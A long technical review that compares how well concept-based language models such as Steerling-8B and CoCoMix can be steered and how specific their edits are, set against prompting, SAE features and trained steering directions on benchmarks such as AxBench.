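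The closest thing to a measurement is an experiment on harmful requests in *Alignment Without Retraining*. Guide Labs reports that the share of prompts producing harmful answers fell from 80 to 29 percent. The intervention combined suppression with copying activations from a refusal sentence, and the post doesn't report the effect of suppression alone, so the copied activations could account for most of the drop.

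Guide Labs published no further steering results in its posts up to mid-June 2026, and the August paper doesn't fill these gaps. Outsiders could fill some of them, because the base model's weights are public. They could inject several hundred concepts, record which activations stay near zero, and score suppression on suitable prompts. Repeating the comparison with and without steering phases would be difficult, because Guide Labs released the software for running the model but not the code for training it.

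## How specific the edits are

Steerling-8B's steering scores and the CoCoMix samples don't show how specific an edit is. A suppressed concept may still affect the output through a path the edit doesn't change, and any edit may change content unrelated to its target.

### Routes around an edited concept

In CoCoMix, later layers can still read a suppressed concept from the token's own hidden state h, since the prediction head computed the concept's logit from h. The concept loss makes this easier because it trains the layers below the head to put the labelled concepts into h in a form that one matrix can read, and the later layers could learn to read the same pattern.

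We don't know how much the later layers rely on the concept vector. Inserting it improved prediction, so its contents are probably easier to get from the vector than from the hidden state h, but the later layers can use both. They can also attend to the hidden states of earlier tokens, which contain the subject of the prompt. If the operator suppresses the politics/law concept, a neighbouring concept for courts or elections may still be among the 32 in the vector.

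In Steerling-8B, the logit of a token y is an exact sum of three parts:

logit of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

If an operator sets one known concept's activation to 0 and holds the remainder ε fixed, the unknown concepts (û) and ε still contribute to the hidden state. They probably contain some of the suppressed concept because of how Madsen and colleagues train û. The training target for û is the hidden state minus the embeddings of the concepts the automatic annotator assigned to the passage. When the annotator misses a concept, the target still includes it, and the model learns to represent it without a label. Some misses are unavoidable because the annotator can assign only a limited number of concepts to each chunk. Even a correct label removes only one fixed vector, so anything about the concept that this vector doesn't capture stays in the target.

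To save parameters and computation, the researchers confined the 101,196 unknown concept embeddings to 256 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. The unknown concepts can't represent anything outside those dimensions, so whatever the known concepts don't capture there ends up in the remainder, ε.

These routes are less of a problem for the suppression method in the August paper than for an activation edit. Its negative push acts on the hidden state before the model splits it into three parts, and its gated subtraction lowers the logits of words related to publishing, no matter which part raised them. But the push is not applied to the prompt, so the masked positions can still pick up the concept from the prompt through attention.

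### How much passes through the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction passes through concepts with a ratio they call concept contribution:

contribution = (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

They average this ratio over predictions on held-out text. The table shows it with two of their other measures, explained below.

| Measure | End of pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
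|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Token alignment, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

After mid-training, the remainder accounts for about 12 percent of the logit magnitude. The other 88 percent comes from known and unknown concepts together, so the ratio doesn't show how much the known ones contribute. In the earlier toy example, "journal" had a logit of 4, of which the known publishing concept supplied 3.0, the other concepts 0.2 and the remainder 0.8. The concepts' contribution is therefore 3.2/4.0 = 0.80. It would also be 0.80 if an unknown concept supplied the 3.0 and the known concepts only 0.2, but then suppressing the known concepts would hardly lower the logit. Guide Labs has to compute the known concepts' part separately to get the ratio, so it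 could easily report that part too.

The absolute values cause another problem. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 5, and the remainder adds 1. The concepts' contribution is then 10/11, or 0.91, even though they cancel out and the final logit of 1 comes entirely from the remainder.

A model without a remainder would score 1.0 whatever its concepts meant. Madsen and colleagues tried leaving the remainder, ε, out of a smaller model. They decided to keep it because the model lost too much capability without it, so the remainder carries more than noise.

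The independence loss measures how strongly the known and unknown parts vary together:

independence loss = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(m − 1))

The rows of Φ and Ψ are k̂ and û at the m masked positions of a batch, after subtracting their averages, and d is the number of entries in the hidden state. The loss is zero if no entry of û is correlated with any entry of k̂. It stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to the heavy masking at that stage and the model's growing reliance on its own concept predictions. For mid-training, they added a second penalty on overlap between the remainder and the known concepts, and the loss between known and unknown concepts fell by 19 percent.

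Because the loss squares the covariances, this corresponds to a drop of about 10 percent in their overall size. The loss also depends on the vectors' lengths, so halving the length of û would divide it by four. Mid-training limited each position to its 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts, which may have shortened both vectors. Part of the improvement could therefore come from shorter vectors rather than better separation of their contents. A correlation would avoid this because it divides out size.

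Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the output matrix is also linear and a logit is the sum of its three parts. That is a good reason for using it to divide up a logit, but for suppression, the measure misses a good deal of the dependence between concepts. Suppose an unknown concept is active when a known concept's activation is 0.5 and inactive when it is 0 or 1. If the three values are equally common, the covariance is zero, although the two activations are dependent.

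Suppression could fail even if known and unknown concepts were completely statistically independent. Suppose a known and an unknown concept each made "journal" more likely at an independently chosen random half of all positions. Neither would help predict the other, but after an operator suppressed the known concept, the unknown one would still make "journal" more likely at half of all positions. The loss also combines all concepts into one number, so a complete unlabelled duplicate of a single rare concept would barely change it.

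### Concept leakage

A named concept can also carry information unrelated to its name. This is called concept leakage, and it has been studied mainly in concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts from an input and then predict a label from those concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) credits Margeloiu and others (2021) with showing leakage in models that learn both steps together, and Mahinpei and others with later showing it in models that learn one step after the other. Leakage occurs when a concept prediction is a number such as 0.7 rather than a yes or no. Both 0.7 and 0.9 mean that the concept is probably present, so the model can learn to use the difference between them to store other information.

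A model can predict concepts accurately while its concept activations also encode unrelated information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in its concept "young" because this helped it predict the label "male". Similarly, Steerling-8B's high detection accuracy doesn't show that its activations contain only the information their labels describe.

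*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes between inter-concept leakage, where one concept's representation contains extra information about another concept, and task leakage, where it contains information about the label that the concept itself doesn't explain. In a language model, the label is the next word. Raising a concept with inter-concept leakage could raise a second concept too, and raising one with task leakage could make words unrelated to either concept more likely.

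Leakage makes edits less reliable as well as less specific. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) says it reduces the ability to intervene, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points to one reason. A human edit replaces everything the model had stored in a concept with only the intended information. If an activation of 0.7 for "sports" also encodes gender, setting it to 1 removes the model's information about gender.

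To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's own predictions for known concepts with the correct labels, which cannot carry extra information. They did this early in pretraining and later only half the time. They phased the replacement out during mid-training so that the model would learn to work with its own predictions, and did not use it in instruction tuning. CoCoMix has no such protection at any stage, and its logits have no upper limit, so they can carry more hidden information than an activation between 0 and 1.

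Leakage is hard to measure in either design. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* defines it as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts. CoCoMix and Steerling-8B both have side channels, and the definition makes an exception for such models because they can legitimately beat that limit.

The test in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* would be easier to adapt. It trains one simple classifier on a model's predicted concepts and another on the true concepts, starting with concepts that have little to do with the label, and compares the two classifiers' accuracy. For Steerling-8B, a researcher could try to predict the gender of the people in a passage from the activations of sports concepts, and then from the sports labels alone. If the activations predict gender better, they may be leaking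 information about it. They may also be more detailed than yes-or-no labels, for instance by reflecting how much of a passage is about sports, so the test would need labels that record degree. No such measurement is known for a language model.

### What else an edit changes

When a model keeps a fixed number of concepts, as CoCoMix does with TopK, editing one can directly change which others are kept. Steerling-8B keeps at most 32 known concepts per position, so an activation edit could have the same effect there if it comes before the selection. In a passage about publishing, for example, a closely related concept may replace a deleted one.

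Overlapping directions are probably a larger problem. Giving each concept its own embedding doesn't prevent overlap, because 134,928 embeddings can't all be perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless write that their concept module avoids superposition because the embeddings are separate. If two concept directions have a dot product of 0.5, adding the first at strength γ also moves the hidden state by γ/2 along the second. Two randomly chosen directions would typically overlap by less than 0.02, which is negligible for any one pair, but related concepts may overlap far more. Anyone can check this in the public weights.

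A human study suggests that many concepts in the library are similar to others in it. For each concept, the researchers listed the words unusually common in passages with that label, and annotators rated from 1 to 5 how well various labels fitted the list. The concept's own label averaged 3.98 and the label of a similar concept from the library averaged 2.72, so the words typical of one concept often partly fit another.

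Annotators also judged whether the word lists for 100 concepts made sense without a label. They recognised a concept in 55 percent of responses and called the list incoherent or noisy in 17 percent. The words came from the training text rather than the model's output, so these results concern the library and its labels, not the effect of an edit.

The token-alignment rating is a more direct measure of an edit's effect. For a random sample of concepts, Madsen and colleagues multiplied each embedding by the output matrix, listed the tokens it raises most, and had a language model rate how well those tokens matched the concept's label and description. A rating of 4 means that most tokens fit, with minor noise, and 3 means that some fit but a significant number are off-topic. The average of 3.77 suggests that a typical embedding raises mostly the right words and a few stray ones, so injecting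 the concept raises the stray words too.

No training loss rewarded this match directly before the steering phases, so 3.73 at the end of pretraining is a good result. But the average could still be 3.73 if as many as 31 percent of the embeddings got the lowest rating and the rest got the highest. The rating also covers only the top tokens in a vocabulary of 100,281, and none that the direction lowers. The judge was the same Mistral model that had tagged the documents from which Guide Labs built the library, so it may share any odd groupings in the library.

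Loss of fluency is another side effect of injection, and it can affect any sentence, even one that doesn't mention the target.

### Side effects measured in other models

The most detailed measurements of unwanted changes come from steering ordinary models with SAE features. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested 300 features in each of four models by adding each feature's direction to the hidden state of the last token in short Wikipedia passages. Stability measures how consistently the edit changes the logits along the same line across passages, with a maximum of 1. Collateral spread counts how many features at a later layer change noticeably, relative to the size of the change in the logits.

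In GPT-2, features whose directions lay close to many others tended to disturb more features (a rank correlation of 0.47). Duan used this kind of geometric information to predict which features would steer cleanly, then tested the predictions on new text. The features predicted to be clean had 13 percent less collateral spread than those predicted to be messy, and a stability of 0.61 compared with 0.54. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar selection reduced collateral spread by about a quarter, but stability was only about 0.2 in both groups. The same push in this model changed the logits in very different directions depending on the passage.

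These numbers don't apply to CoCoMix, even though its concepts come from GPT-2. CoCoMix learns new columns for its matrix W, which may be crowded in different places, and Duan used a different SAE at a different layer. Llama's low stability also doesn't show that Steerling-8B is equally unstable, because Steerling-8B's mid-training included injection.

Duan found that, for Llama, the best single predictor of collateral spread was how strongly a direction would change the logits if added just before the output. Madsen and colleagues could rank all 33,732 known concepts by this measure before steering any of them, because they already compute the necessary dot products to calibrate steering strength. They would still have to check the ranking against actual edits, since the best predictor differed from model to model.

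Another way to measure specificity is to count the answers that steering changes. *CorrSteer* (2025) steered Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, through SAE features while it answered MMLU questions. One version of the method changed 879 answers, while fine-tuning changed 2,724 and reached about the same accuracy. The paper reports a side-effect ratio of 0.21 for this version, which matches the share of changed answers that apparently went from right to wrong (182 of 879). The ratio was higher on tasks with longer answers, where steering accumulates over more tokens. CoCoMix and Steerling-8B may well have the same problem, because both repeat their edits throughout a text.

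CorrSteer aimed to improve accuracy rather than to insert a topic, so its figures provide little evidence about how specific concept edits are. The same count would still be useful for Steerling-8B, because Madsen and colleagues ran their capability benchmarks without steering. An operator who amplifies "Marine Sea Life" would also want to know how many law or arithmetic questions the model then gets wrong.

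### Tests that would settle the question

The most informative test would score steered text for every concept, not just the target. Guide Labs could do this with the classifier it used to assign library concepts to its entire training corpus. For CoCoMix, GPT-2 and its SAE could do the scoring.

A text steered toward tenancy law should mention rent and courts more often than an unsteered text about something else, so a better baseline is the text the model writes when a prompt asks for tenancy law. Concepts that are much more common under injection than under prompting would then count as side effects.

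Random edits of equal size would show how much of this comes from simply disturbing the model. In Steerling-8B, a random direction is unlikely to align closely with any token, so at the same γ it would usually raise the top logit less than a concept direction does. A fair test would therefore include one control with the same γ and another with the same largest increase in a logit. In CoCoMix, a researcher could replace the concept's column in W with a random vector of the same length, which would leave the logits and the TopK selection unchanged.

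A test of suppression should check whether the concept is still available to the model. A researcher could train a probe on the layers after the edit and see whether it still detects the concept. In Steerling-8B, it is quicker to run the model's own concept detector on û + ε alone, though the detector was not trained on such partial states. Since information can be present without being used, the researcher should also try to elicit the concept.

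Suppose a researcher suppresses the concept "academic and commercial publishing" and then asks the model whether a journal usually sends a manuscript to reviewers before printing it. The answer is "yes", a word that gated subtraction is unlikely to penalise. If the model still answers many such questions correctly, the edit has suppressed the vocabulary of publishing but not the concept. If it fails, the researcher should repeat the questions with a random edit of equal size to check whether general damage to the model could explain the failure.

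## How the results compare with prompting and with other steering methods

An operator can get a model to write about tenancy law without CoCoMix or Steerling-8B. The simplest way is to ask for the topic in the prompt. The operator could also fine-tune the model on examples, or estimate a direction for the topic in an ordinary model and add it to the hidden states. AxBench, the benchmark whose scoring method Guide Labs used, compares these alternatives.

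### What AxBench found

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered the 2- and 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 at two layers each. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the labels of an existing SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses containing each concept, and 72 of Gemma's ordinary responses served as counterexamples.

The steered model then answered ten everyday instructions per concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency, and for how well it followed the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the one that did best on half the instructions, and scored it on the other half.

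They also tested how well the methods detect concepts in text. The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and layer. A dash marks methods that don't detect concepts in Gemma's hidden states.

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | – | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the hidden states | – | 0.741 |
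| LoRA | Trains small changes to the model's weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Subtracts the average hidden state without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Adds the direction of the feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Adds the direction of the feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
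| Linear probe | Adds the direction of a trained classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting's lead came mostly from the larger model, where its score rose to about 1.07. On the smaller model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at one layer, close to prompting's 0.698.

A direction that detects a concept well can be nearly useless for steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than an SAE feature. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect concepts raised their AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The high AUC of Steerling-8B's concept detectors is therefore weak evidence that its concepts steer well.

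Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to steer the model toward it. The dot product of the vector with the hidden state measures how strongly the concept is present. The method adds the same vector back in proportion to the strongest of these measurements, and training adjusts the vector until the model assigns a high probability to the example responses. Steerling-8B's steering phases have a similar aim, but they also train the model, whereas ReFT-r1 leaves Gemma's weights unchanged.

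### Why Guide Labs' scores can't go in the same table

Guide Labs tested a base model that continued a fixed prompt, so there was no instruction to follow and no third score for following it. In AxBench, a fluent answer that clearly contains the concept but only partly follows the instruction gets ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5. Without the instruction rating, it would score 2. Guide Labs' quality score is lower for text unconnected to the prompt, but continuing a fixed opening with a new topic is probably easier than working that topic into an answer to an unrelated question.

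The scores are also averaged differently. AxBench computes a harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results, whereas Guide Labs' main figure is the harmonic mean of two averages. Guide Labs' stricter figure of 0.963 for the final model is closer to AxBench's method, but it still comes from different concepts and a different judge. Steerling-8B's main score of 1.148 is therefore not evidence that steering it works better than prompting Gemma.

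Comparing each method with prompting on the same model seems fairer, but the ratio also depends on how well the model responds to prompts. With injection, the pretrained Steerling-8B reached 88 percent of its prompting score (1.020 against 1.156). ReFT-r1 reached 91 percent at layer 10 of the smaller Gemma and 59 percent at layer 20 of the larger one. Its own score hardly changed, but the ratio fell because the larger model responds better to prompts. The pretrained Steerling-8B had no instruction tuning, which probably lowered its prompting score and made injection look better.

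### Choosing SAE features for their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench used the wrong SAE features. Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but the feature may have little influence on what the model writes. The paper distinguishes input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly promote particular words.

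To find output features, Arad and colleagues multiply a feature's decoder vector by the model's output matrix and list the 20 tokens it favours most. They then amplify the feature strongly while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens:

output score ≈ (1 − rank of the token / vocabulary size) × probability of the token

The score is close to 1 if the amplified feature makes one of its own tokens almost certain. Computing the score takes one pass through the model and no examples of the concept.

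One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" but had an output score of only 0.000005. Weak steering with it had no effect, and strong steering produced "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 made words for hair more likely and had an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. In general, input features were common in early layers and output features in late ones.

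On AxBench, Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. Their steering scores on the larger Gemma were 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark. Without the filter, their scores were 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself improved steering by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the two- to threefold improvement they report must come from other differences between the two experiments.

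The filter also removes concepts, and in a separate test a threshold of only 0.01 excluded about 60 percent of features. The excluded concepts may be hard for every method, so an average over the remaining concepts isn't comparable with another method's average over all 500. The filter doesn't help an operator who needs one of the excluded concepts.

Bad labels may matter as much as the choice of features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled SAE features using the tags people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched each tag to features that were active in posts with that tag and inactive in others, then kept the 50 best matches per site. For several sites, steering scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but below prompting. Dropping the output score from their selection made only a modest difference. These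 figures cover only the best matches, and the tags were simpler than the original labels, which helped prompting too.

CoCoMix's training labels may favour output features, because Tack and colleagues choose the labels by each concept's estimated effect on GPT-2's next-token loss rather than by how active the concept is. If Arad and colleagues are right, concepts chosen this way should steer better. No published test has measured this, and there are reasons to doubt it. Attribution estimates the effect on the actual next token, while the output score measures whether a large increase in the feature promotes its own typical tokens. The labels come from a middle layer of GPT-2, and in Gemma the features in middle layers scored low as both input and output features. CoCoMix also learns a new vector for each concept, which may not have the same effect as the feature in GPT-2.

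Tack and colleagues have already trained one 69M model with attribution labels and another with the most active concepts as labels. As a first test, someone could amplify the same concepts in both models and compare the text they generate.

### Directions fitted after training

DiffMean computes a direction from averages. A more powerful approach starts with a random direction and trains it, with the model's weights frozen, until adding it makes the model produce example responses that contain the concept. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed two things about this approach.

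They train the strength α together with the direction v, instead of searching for a good strength afterwards. Training both is difficult because the model receives only the product αv, and either factor can change too fast or hardly at all. Based on their analysis, they recommend learning rates that scale inversely with each other. In a model whose hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the entries of v start at around 1/64 and α starts at a multiple of 64.

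They also add the vector to only a few tokens of the prompt, and using the first two and last two worked best overall. The model then writes its answer without further edits to its hidden states. The concept reaches the answer because later tokens attend to the edited prompt tokens. Steerling-8B's procedure instead adds the vector at positions the model has yet to fill in, not in the prompt.

The table shows AxBench scores at one layer of each model. The scores for Alibaba's Qwen model cover 100 concepts instead of 500.

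| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| Trained direction, strength fixed at 1 during training | 0.072 | 0.024 | – |
| Trained direction, strength varied during training | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Trained direction and strength | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Same, on prompt tokens only | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
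| Same, also trained on pairs of responses | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The version in the last row is trained on pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without it, so that the steered model prefers the one with the concept. This version beats prompting on two of the three models, though by only 0.042 on Qwen. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting still leads clearly.

Restricting the edit to the prompt also does less damage. On a short version of the GSM8K mathematics test, Gemma-2-9B answered 93 percent of the questions correctly without steering. With directions trained without pairs, accuracy fell to 9 percent when the edit applied to every token and to 68 percent when it applied only to the prompt. Prompting reduced accuracy to 89 percent. Steerling-8B also receives its edit throughout the text, so the same test would be worth running on that model.

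The prompt-only edit has a weakness with long prompts. On the mathematics prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long, the smaller models expressed the concept less successfully with this edit than with the edit at every token. On Gemma-2-9B, the overall score was 0.49 for the prompt-only edit, 0.64 for the edit at every token and 1.33 for prompting. On Qwen, the prompt-only edit did better than the edit at every token.

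Each new concept also needs 72 example responses and its own training run. Steerling-8B comes with directions for its 33,732 labelled concepts, which is a practical advantage even if a fitted direction would steer better.

### Other models prepared for steering during training

The operator steers Mancelle-3B by changing the SAE-based units that the model receives through its separate encoder, not by adding a direction. Castillo and colleagues explain the benefit using the example of a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer from the preceding text which source it should imitate, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit can change its behaviour. If a separate input specifies the source, the preceding text has less influence.

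In the test on 100 AxBench concepts, the mixture of units came either from labelled examples of each concept or from a one-sentence description of it. Only the second version shows steering on held-out concepts, because the small network that processes the descriptions was trained on other concepts.

Mancelle-3B steered more strongly than prompting, LoRA, DiffMean and a linear probe did on Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary model of similar size. DiffMean came close only at strengths where text quality had collapsed. Mancelle-3B had a similar concept score to prompted Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, but its text quality was lower. Those two models were trained on over twenty times as many tokens as Mancelle-3B.

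A Pythia model fine-tuned to follow steering prompts scored higher for concept than Mancelle-3B, so training a model to steer well doesn't have to begin in pretraining. Mancelle-3B's clearer advantage was its resistance to prompts designed to remove the concept. Under one such attack, it kept 88 to 92 percent of its concept score, compared with 85 percent for the fine-tuned Pythia and 19 to 26 percent for prompting on the two stronger models. An attacker who could directly change Mancelle-3B's internal vectors weakened the steering about as much as in ordinary models.

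Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, removed the need for a separate SAE. In all but the last two layers, their models keep only the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 numbers in each hidden state and set the rest to zero. Individual numbers, which the researchers call neurons, then tend to specialise in recognisable concepts, as SAE features do. To steer, the operator adds a constant between 5 and 30 to one neuron at every position before the model selects the 64 largest. Unlike multiplying a CoCoMix logit, this raises the value even if it was negative.

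The evidence consists of four continuations of "Once upon a time," steered using neurons that the researchers selected for their specialisation and labelled by hand. The samples for "history" and "science" are readable and on topic. The sample for "work" is a repetitive passage about engines and a power plant, and the one for "number" is a broken string of number words. Takahashi and colleagues report no concept or quality scores.

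The benchmark results don't support the paper's claim that its models keep their original capabilities. In the largest model, accuracy on the ARC-Easy science questions fell from 64 to 33 percent, and perplexity on held-out text rose from 9.3 to 11.6. CoCoMix, by contrast, lowered perplexity.

### Does a direction the model learned to use steer better?

Madsen and colleagues argue that methods applied after training have to explain a model that never learned to make those explanations usable, whereas Steerling-8B already uses its concept embeddings to produce its output. The linear probe's failure in AxBench supports their claim about methods applied after training, since the probe found information that was easy to read but hard to use for steering.

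*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It tested versions of one model saved during training, each after brief fine-tuning on conversations. Steering with an estimated direction for anger began to work only about 68 percent of the way through training, well after the model could write angrily when asked. Directions for sadness, surprise and disgust began to work later and less well. But the researchers estimated the directions with principal component analysis, which finds the main line along which examples differ and was one of the weakest steering methods in AxBench. A trained direction might have worked much earlier.

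The results of Bao and colleagues count against the broader claim that estimated directions steer poorly. However, their directions could also be called learned, because they train each one by gradient descent specifically for steering. Steerling-8B's embeddings are trained mainly to help predict masked words, and only about 1 percent of mid-training taught the model to respond to injection. Steerling-8B may have an advantage because its weights also adapted to the directions, but whether this outweighs training a direction for steering alone is an open question.

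In the closest existing comparison, Mancelle-400M outperformed an ordinary model trained on the same data. However, Mancelle's operator edits an encoder's input rather than a direction, and the ordinary model was not given the strongest fitted directions.

A direct test could use Steerling-8B's public weights. For each of several hundred concepts, a researcher would compute one direction with DiffMean, train another for steering, and compare both with the model's own embedding. The researcher would apply all three at the same layers and positions, try the same number of strengths for each on one set of prompts, and score the best strength on another set. Equal tuning is essential because the handling of strength can greatly affect the score. In Bao and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-9B, changing how training handled the strength raised the score of the same kind of direction from 0.024 to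 0.821, a bigger difference than AxBench found between any two methods that steer by adding a direction.

If the model's own embeddings steered better, that would support Guide Labs' claim for this model. Testing whether training with concepts makes a model easier to steer would also require a second model trained without them. Guide Labs has trained smaller models with and without the concept module to study the trade-offs of interpretability, so it could run this comparison without training a new 8-billion-parameter model.
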